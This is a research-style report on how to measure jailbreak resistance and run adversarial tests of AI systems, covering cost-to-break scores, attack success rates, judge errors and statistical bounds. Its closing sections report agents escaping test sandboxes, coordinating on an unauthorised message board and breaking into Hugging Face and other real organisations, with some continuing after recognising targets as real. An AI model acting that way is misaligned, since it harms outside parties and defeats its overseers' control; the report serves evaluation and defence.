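The drop from 18 to 1 is the biggest problem with using the system for AI. Physical products usually have this problem to a lesser degree, because someone who has opened one smartcard with laboratory equipment usually has to repeat much of the work to open the next. A jailbreak written as text scales from the start because copying it takes almost no effort. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" in a presentation on how evaluators rate attacks.

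The smartcard industry's version of the method offers a partial remedy by giving one score for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it afterwards. Safeguard testers could likewise score how hard a jailbreak is to find and how hard it is to use, and could check the second score by giving the finished jailbreak to someone with no experience and timing them.

Automation also reduces the effort of discovery. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published attacks into working code and whose coding stage takes about 20 minutes on average. An evaluator who gave an attack four points for custom software last year may have to give it none today. The Common Criteria manual allows for this in principle, noting that freely distributed tools can let people attack without much expertise. But a certificate is hard to keep accurate if the tools improve every month.

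The score also counts elapsed time, not hours of work. If 500 people attack a chatbot and one of them succeeds within a day, the elapsed time adds no points, even though together they may have worked for thousands of hours. The same is true of a program that runs many searches in parallel. Chance also matters with language models, since an attack may work on one try in 50. The manual states that its basic model leaves out reliance on unlikely events.

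Updates are harder still to handle because they can raise or lower the result. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested two versions of xAI's Grok with the same set of attacks. Among an expert's attacks, ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of harm, at least roughly as many worked on the newer version as on the older one. The old version's safety score would have been too low for the new version in biology and perhaps too high in the other areas.

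The point values are a convention. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. For AI, the list of factors is more useful than the total. If a report gives the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment behind each attack, readers can re-score the attack when one of these factors changes.

### How AI testers state effort

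The measure AISI has used most prominently is the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system AISI has tested, but the time needed has risen for some models and some harms. For biological misuse, it rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, from ten minutes to seven hours according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies.

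The gain was narrow. Davies reports that jailbreaking another model took about five hours for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, for instance in separate programs that check each conversation.

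Seven hours is a big improvement on ten minutes, but it still isn't much. At the $100 hourly wage METR assumes in its protocol, the work would cost $700. That is within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker in RAND's classes, though an amateur would struggle to hire someone with the skills of AISI's team. As experts learn and build better tools, the same safeguard should take them less time, so a rise in that time over several years is better evidence than any single figure.

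Counting queries, or attempts sent to the system, reduces this dependence on the person. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search needed a median of 13 attempts to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 14 and 46 to break a defended one, and 58 to break an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Using GPT-5 Mini instead of Gemini therefore added more attempts than any of the defences on Gemini did. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the difficulty. Query counts are also a poor way to compare people with programs, because a person may think for an hour before sending one message.

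Money can combine labour and computing in one figure. Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated in July 2026 how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak by random search:

1. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published jailbreaks, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.
2. They tried every attack on a few harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.
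3. Attacks that worked on at least half of the requests in an area went on to a larger set of requests, and the survivors to a full set of 72.
4. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
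| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But they mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, only more effectively, so the random search was a good guide to which model was weaker in which areas. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and exclude the work of building it, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

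The zeros need careful interpretation because all 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that adjust to the target's answers. By the norm that Kerckhoffs proposed, this is a minimum test. A model that fails it has a serious problem, but passing doesn't rule out vulnerability to an adaptive attacker. FAR.AI also presents it as a minimum test and calls its pass mark a "Minimal Standard".

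A developer can offer a bounty for breaking a safeguard and let outsiders decide whether the reward is worth the effort, but the meaning of the result depends on the terms. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues paid $200 to whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge and up to $8,000 for the best overall scores, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked. An unclaimed reward may mean that the safeguard is strong, or only that the people able to break it could earn more elsewhere. A developer should therefore publish how many people tried, for how long, and what they knew.

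Some European product testing fixes the amount of effort beforehand, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The standard described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) sets the evaluators' skill levels and plans the time for each task. Two chatbots would be much easier to compare if each had faced, say, 200 hours of work by testers of similar skill. The fixed amount must still be large enough to give testers a realistic chance of breaking the safeguards of the better-protected chatbot.

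### From effort to a decision

None of these figures tells a developer whether its safeguards are good enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for reaching that decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some limit what the system will do for a user, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other measures working over time.
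3. Gather evidence from red teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will invent new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning for criticism.

The principles allow developers to withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved. Developers should still give the red team these details, or its attack will be weaker than the norm requires.

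AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with collaborators including Redwood Research, adds a way to connect effort with harm. Testers estimate how much work it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer combines that estimate with the model's abilities and assumptions about who would misuse it to calculate how much misuse the safeguards would deter. After release, repeated tests or a jailbreak bounty show whether the estimate still holds.

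Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people want dangerous help in a year, and that 200 of them have the skill and patience to find a ten-minute jailbreak but only five could manage a seven-hour one. Raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours would cut the number who succeed from 200 to five. But if one of the five posts the method, all 1,000 can use it until the developer blocks it, so the outcome then depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices.

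### "Cost to break" or "broken"

Nasr and colleagues chose to ask whether a defence fails rather than how hard it is to break. They don't object to security that rests on the difficulty of a calculation, as good encryption does, if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that a rented cluster of chips can break in a day doesn't meet that standard. Any estimate of how hard a defence is to break is also provisional, because it is based on the easiest attack found so far and somebody may find an easier one.

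The label "broken" applies to everything AISI has tested, so it can't help a buyer choose between products or show a developer whether a year of work on its filters achieved anything. Other industries accept that protection is imperfect and measure how good it is. Makers of safes, for instance, advertise how many minutes a burglar with certain tools would need. The rating is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, and because opening one safe doesn't open the others.

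A hosted model can meet the first of these conditions if its developer watches for attacks, bans accounts and blocks new jailbreaks quickly. It meets the second only while the attack stays private. Cost to break is therefore a reasonable measure for a hosted model if the developer reports the cost of discovery, the cost of reuse and the usual time to a fix. When anyone can download a model's parameters, the developer can't detect or block attacks on those copies, and a single published method can keep working on all of them. Reporting that such a model's safeguards have been broken therefore describes their strength almost fully.

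Whether a defence can be broken at all is also the right question for a paper that proposes a new one, since other people will build on it. For harms so severe that a single success would be a disaster, knowing the average cost of an attack is little comfort, because it takes only one attacker willing to pay more. If testers find no way to break the defence, they can't say what breaking it would cost, but they can report the effort that failed, for example 300 hours of attempts by four experts who knew the design.

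## Turning attacks into measurements

Testers often summarise an adversarial test as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals they achieved. A developer might report that jailbreaks worked on 12% of harmful requests, down from 30% for its previous model. The drop could mean that the new model is safer, but the rate would also fall if the testers made fewer attempts, chose different requests or judged the answers more leniently. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, examines when two success rates can be compared and finds that published comparisons often don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

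Most of their examples involve models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, so the scores don't show how current models would perform. The methods are still relevant because testers calculate success rates in the same ways today.

### What a success rate estimates

In a medical trial, the survival rate among the enrolled patients matters mainly as an estimate for future patients. Nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers define what it estimates with a "probabilistic threat model". It has three parts:

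- a success criterion, s, which settles whether a given response to a given request really counts as a failure of the system
- a distribution of goals, D, meaning the wider population of harmful requests that the test should represent, and how common each kind is
- conditions, C, which cover what the attacker knows, can reach and can spend

Testers want to estimate α, the probability that an attack under conditions C meets criterion s on a goal drawn at random from D. This probability also depends on how many tries count toward each goal. Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a list of prompts in place of D and a judge in place of s, and estimate α as the share of goals that the judge marks as achieved.

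For the online shop's refund agent, s would be that the shop's policy forbids the payment, and the two employees who read the policy would be the judge. D would be the mix of false claims that fraudsters make. C would include the fraudster's 20 accounts, three weeks and $10,000.

Two success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they estimate (their values of α) are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, don't meet this requirement. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its α. A precise definition of failure isn't enough to meet either requirement. Testers could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

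Using the same procedure on two systems doesn't guarantee comparable scores. If a developer trained its new model on the test prompts, the old and new models' scores don't measure the same thing. Some comparisons even require different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and judges.

### One try against hundreds

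If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This grows quickly:

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Nearly 100% |

The last column matches a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established attack. Their attack left the harmful request unchanged and asked the model for eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if a judge found that response harmful. The established attack took 500 steps to refine a string of characters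 to add to the request, but then got only one response.

The 0.89 is therefore a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a single-try rate. If every request had the same chance of success, a success rate of about 0.56% per response would be enough to reach 0.89 in 392 tries. The result shows that a patient attacker could get harmful answers from the model, but not that the new attack was better. A fairer comparison would also give the rival attack 392 tries, perhaps using 392 of the strings it produced along the way.

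Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as they increased the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Two extreme cases show how this can happen. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the single-try and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If instead each request succeeds 20% of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Higher temperatures moved the model some way from the first case toward the second. For the same reason, testers can't rely on the formula when they put in an average success rate for a varied set of requests.

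Sending the same plain request repeatedly is a strong attack, and any more sophisticated attack should have to beat it. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, with roughly 50 tries per request. The best method had a success rate of 0.88 against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0.31 for their baseline of one try at the plain request. When Chouldechova's team sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. The team used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 0.6. Users of many hosted chatbots can't raise the temperature, so repeated plain requests are best suited as a baseline for open-weight models.

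Repeating a request can also produce a successful attack at the default temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model at their software's default temperature. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, a model judge counted 25 of the 50 as successes, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

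They also showed that the number of tries can decide which of two attacks looks better. On another small model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 32% with a single response. When both could use at most five responses, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. In the second test, the rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

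Testers can avoid most of these problems by giving every attack, and the unmodified request, the same number of tries under the same settings. Attacks given equal tries may still use different amounts of compute, since some use other models to write their prompts. As with capability scores, it is even better to plot the success rate against the budget, which here is the number of tries. To do this, testers have to log every try, not just the final result for each goal.

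### Requests that aren't harmful

The 0.83 is a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 was, because many of the 160 requests were harmless. One asked for "tips for successfully using adult dating apps". Chu and colleagues had written ten requests for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the plain requests counted as successes on the first try. Testers who see rates that high without any attack should reread their prompts before they blame the model.

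Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more often for requests about political activities than for any other category, at over 80%. But when Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time, they found only one that would clearly have broken the policy if answered. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate. Llama 3 replied to that one by asking for more details, which the policy didn't forbid.

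Before a test, someone who knows the policy should write down what a violating answer to each prompt would contain. If nobody can describe one, the prompt doesn't belong in the test. Testers should also drop prompts whose violating answers would be trivial, or score them separately.

Even valid prompts rarely show that a model is weaker on one kind of harm than another. The prompts about fraud may be easier than those about explosives, and testers have no accepted way to match their difficulty. The comparison makes sense if both sets sample what users really ask, because the difference then describes how often each kind of failure happens in use, though not which safeguard is harder to break.

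### Judges that make mistakes

A test with hundreds of tries per goal produces far more responses than people can read, so testers usually leave the judging to a program. The crudest programs look for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By keyword matching, it succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks they tested. Its success rate was 62.7% when judged by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when judged by a language model with detailed scoring instructions. When the researchers read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of the 50 were just the request translated back into English.

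Less crude judges also make errors, and their effect is easy to calculate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal and a true success rate of α, the judge will on average report

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One nevertheless appears at 0.46 and the other at 0.60. The error rates follow from these figures:

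1. Half the responses are harmful, so accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Setting this to 0.8 gives TPR − FPR = 0.6.
2. The reported rate is (TPR + FPR)/2, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second.
3. Solving the two equations gives a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

The table applies these rates to 100 responses from each system.

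| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses it counts as harmful | 8 | 15 |
| Total it reports | 46 | 60 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |

A single accuracy figure for the judge would hide this difference. Testers who know both error rates can reverse the formula and estimate α as (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems. False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With the first system's error rates and a true success rate of 1%, the judge would report a success rate of about 17%.

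Real judges also vary in this way. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) ran 25 scripted conversations against each of nine open-weight models, then checked by hand the verdicts of a small model acting as judge. In each script, the attacker expresses concern about someone else's crime and asks for help preventing it. In one set-up they sent the script as written, and in the other a second model adapted it to the target's replies.

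| Set-up | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to people | Judge's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script as written | 60 of 225 | 19 of 225 | 44 of 206 |
| Script adapted to replies | 113 of 225 | 108 of 225 | 12 of 117 |

Adapting the script roughly doubled the number of successes when the judge scored the conversations, but multiplied it by almost six when people scored them. The judge's instructions suited the adapted conversations, and it was unreliable when the scripted ones drifted off course. Checking the judge on the adapted conversations and applying the correction to the rest wouldn't have fixed this, because it would have lowered the success rate for the script as written only from 27% to about 20%, when the rate by hand was 8%.

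The judge also got the order of the models wrong. With the script as written, it counted 13 successes against Nemotron 3 Nano, the most for any model, and nine against Ministral 3 14B. People found two against Nemotron and seven against Ministral. Human labels aren't perfect either, since some answers are hard for anyone to classify. For example, advice on spotting a forged passport may also help a forger.

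False positives accumulate when a judge scores many responses per goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would, after 50 harmless responses to each goal, count about 39.5% of the goals as achieved, assuming its mistakes are independent. The error could be larger if an attack uses the same judge to guide its search, because the search may find responses that fool the judge.

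To validate a judge, people should label a sample of responses from every model and every kind of attack, including responses that the judge rejected. At least two people should label each response, without knowing which model produced it or what the judge decided. The testers should report the judge's false positive and false negative rates separately for each model and attack. Measuring how often several automated judges agree, as *ADVERSA* (2026) did with three, is a weaker check because the judges may share a mistake.

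For best-of-many tests, checking the judge on a sample of responses may not be enough. If people label 100 harmless responses and the judge gets them all right, its false positive rate could still be close to 3%, and at that rate it would wrongly count 78% of goals as successes after 50 tries. A simpler method is for a person to read the response behind every success the judge reports. If that response is harmless, they read the next one the judge flagged for that goal. This removes the false positives but doesn't find successes that the judge missed.

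Some comparisons are still useful when the judge is imperfect. Suppose testers have shown that, on every system in the test, a judge recognises at least 80% of real successes and wrongly counts at most 20% of failures as successes. If it reports a success rate of 95% for one system and 5% for another, the true rates must be above 93% and below 7%, respectively. But a gap between reported rates of 46% and 60% could be entirely due to the judge's errors.

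### What zero successes show

If no attack succeeds, the observed rate is zero, and the textbook margin of error, which depends on that rate, is zero too. Medical researchers have the same problem with complications that haven't yet occurred in a small trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their usual solution, which is to report an upper bound on the risk.

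The bound comes from the formula for repeated tries. A system with success probability p survives n independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean tries testers need to bound the rate below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

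Suppose 300 tries all fail. The upper bound on the success rate is then 0.99%. At that rate, the system would survive another 100 tries with probability 0.05^(100/300), or 37%, so an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 failures can't rule out a rate of 0.99%.

The bound assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects the next. Neither assumption holds for an attacker who learns from earlier tries. Each refusal gives the attacker a clue about what triggers the safeguard, so later tries can be more likely to succeed, and the attacker can reuse any prompt that works. Failures with fixed prompts, however many, therefore put no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's chance of success. In the study of 12 defences, for example, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but an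 adaptive search often succeeded against it.

Testers can still use the formula for such attackers if they count whole campaigns. Kaur requires each campaign to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If ten such campaigns all failed, the upper bound on a campaign's success rate would be 26%. That bound applies only to attackers with similar skill and resources.

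Fixed prompts also may not resemble what the system will face. A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This comparison doesn't show how similar the test prompts are to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

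Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates, so 300 prompts can give much less information than 300 independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

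### Intervals and repeat runs

Small tests leave a wide range of possible attack success rates, even when some attacks succeed. *ADVERSA* reports jailbreaks in four of 15 conversations, or 26.7%. Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%.

Lempinen and colleagues used the same method for their tests of 25 conversations each. With the adapted script, the judge reported two successes against Qwen 3.5 and three against Nemotron 3 Super. The intervals were 2% to 25% and 4% to 30%, so the test couldn't show which model was safer. Checking by hand changed the counts to three for Qwen and two for Nemotron.

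Detecting an improvement in a model that already fails rarely takes many prompts. If a new version halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

An interval also has to match the unit that testers count. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But users receive responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the published figures are consistent with anywhere from four to 20 harmful responses among the 1,640.

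These intervals cover chance in the sample of prompts or conversations, but many attacks also involve chance in the search itself. An attack program may find a good prompt on one run and miss it on the next. Sampling 100 responses within one run doesn't measure this variation, so testers have to repeat the whole attack with new random seeds. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment only once, so they don't claim statistical significance for any differences they found. Repeating an expensive attack three or five times gives only a rough idea of the variation, but it can show whether a ranking depends on one lucky run.

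### When not to count

Some tests, such as free exploration for examples of failure, shouldn't produce a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues don't think this kind of exploration needs to produce measurements.

Testers also shouldn't count failures they can't define. People may disagree about whether a joke is a hateful stereotype even after reading the same policy. If testers can't agree on a criterion, it's better to publish the examples with each side's reasons, because a failure rate would hide the disagreement. If the disagreement comes from a vague policy, they can ask its owner to clarify it and then count.

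A low failure rate can also distract from how severe a failure is. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon once in 2,000 tries, the rate is only 0.05%, but that one response shows that the model can produce the instructions and that its safeguards can let them through.

Very rare harms are difficult to test for because they require so many tries. To bound a failure rate below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent tries without a failure. Kaur recommends that a developer who can't run that many state that a clean result cannot establish safety for this harm, and name the other evidence it relies on.

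## Permission, containment and rules of engagement

A penetration tester does many of the same things as a criminal, and the work is legal only because the system's owner has agreed to it. Rules of engagement record that agreement in writing, and both sides sign them before the test starts. An adversarial test of an AI system needs them too. But if the system is an agent that can act on its own, an ordinary agreement is not enough, because the agent may harm people who never signed it.

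### What the agreement settles

In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its security, including that of court buildings. Two testers got into a county courthouse at night and, when the police arrived, showed them the state's letter of authorisation. The sheriff had them arrested anyway, because the building belonged to the county, which had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges about four months later.

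NIST's guide SP 800-115 includes a template for rules of engagement. According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, the template covers the purpose and scope, the people involved, the schedule, permitted activity, data handling, incident contacts and signatures. The table applies the main items to the invented online shop whose AI agent pays refunds.

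| Item | What the two sides agree | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who permits the test, and whether they control everything it touches | The shop signs for its own service; the model supplier and the payment company sign for theirs |
| Targets | Systems, accounts, places and dates | The test copy, 20 test accounts and the staff phone line, for three weeks |
| Forbidden actions | What testers may not do even if it would work | Using real customers' accounts, threatening staff, or slowing down the live shop |
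| Data handling | What testers may keep, where, and for how long | A tester who sees a real address reports where it appeared and keeps no copy |
| Emergency contacts | Who answers at any hour | One named person on each side, with a deputy |
| Stop conditions | What ends or pauses the test | Real money moves, or a real customer's data appears |

The essay adds questions for AI tests, such as whether testers may open accounts, enter personal information, keep the model's outputs or exceed normal rate limits. The agreement should also name the person who can halt the test. A tester who finds something severe needs to know whether to explore it further or save the evidence and wait, so that the tester isn't left to decide how much risk the organisation takes.

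An agreement can fix a test's targets and limits and still leave testers free to choose their methods. The common objection that detailed rules make a test predictable applies to rules that script every prompt.

### Duties on both sides

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming lacks the mutual accountability of its older counterpart. They pair each duty of the host, the organisation whose system is being tested, with a duty for the red team.

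| Subject | The host's duty | The red team's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | State the scope, the attackers to prioritise, and the reports or demonstrations it needs | Advise on the rules from experience, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testers through bug bounties and research exemptions | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
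| Disclosure policy | Set a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws in line with the policy |
| Carrying out disclosure | Settle who is responsible and keep the red team informed | Do the work if responsible, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

These duties support each other. A host that threatens to sue will receive fewer reports, and a team that exceeds its limits gives the host a reason to withdraw its protection. But the arrangement works only between parties who have dealt with each other, so it does little for a researcher nobody hired and nothing for a bystander harmed by the test.

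### Researchers without an invitation

Someone who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account has usually accepted terms of service that forbid getting around its safeguards. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets the owner sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who studies whether a model gives racist advice. Copyright law is a further risk because it restricts bypassing technical locks. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because that law did not cause obstacles such as account suspensions.

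Losing an account is often a more immediate threat than legal action, since it ends the research at once. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows their disclosure policies, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To prevent abuse of the second promise, developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or set up an independent appeal against suspensions.

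Longpre and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for some security research, though Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide for themselves who had acted in good faith. OpenAI had extended its policy to academic research on model safety. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues still complained that leading developers' usage policies often fail to protect good-faith security research. Protection therefore depends mainly on each developer's policy, which researchers should read before they start.

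One risk of a safe harbour is that malicious users, once caught, will claim to be researchers. Vetting researchers beforehand makes this harder, but it causes some delay and excludes people without an institution behind them. However the safe harbour is drafted, a developer can waive only its own legal claims. If a researcher uses an agent to attack someone else's website, the website's owner can still sue.

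### The Hugging Face breach

A chatbot under test produces text that people decide how to use, but an agent with tools can log in to accounts, send files and run programs itself. A fault in the test environment can therefore let the agent onto a stranger's computer. This happened to several developers in 2026.

The largest case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it gives customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI assumed the service would only deliver packages, but agents used it to get out of the sandbox. They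 also used it as a message board, although most of them had no permission to communicate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and records that agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

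OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

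The agents' written reasoning shows how badly some of them misjudged what counted as permission. One agent hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part.

The test also pushed agents toward breaking the rules. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. According to METR, many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's makers had included by mistake. These agents could not reach their goal legitimately, and OpenAI's training had not done enough to teach them to stop.

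OpenAI has since begun putting two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests. It requires monitoring of the written reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a severe alert pages the staff on duty, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, since the company used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour.

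### Other tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The security company Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the models did have access.

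| Model | How the test reached a real organisation | Harm | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real website | Four runs took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | No, although its reasoning in all four runs identified the system as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used a security company's credentials to go further | No; its reasoning considered that the internet might be real, then rejected the idea |
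| An internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. The false statement that there was no internet access gave them a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Accurate instructions are therefore worth giving, but they can't replace a barrier, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

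The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected anything either. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

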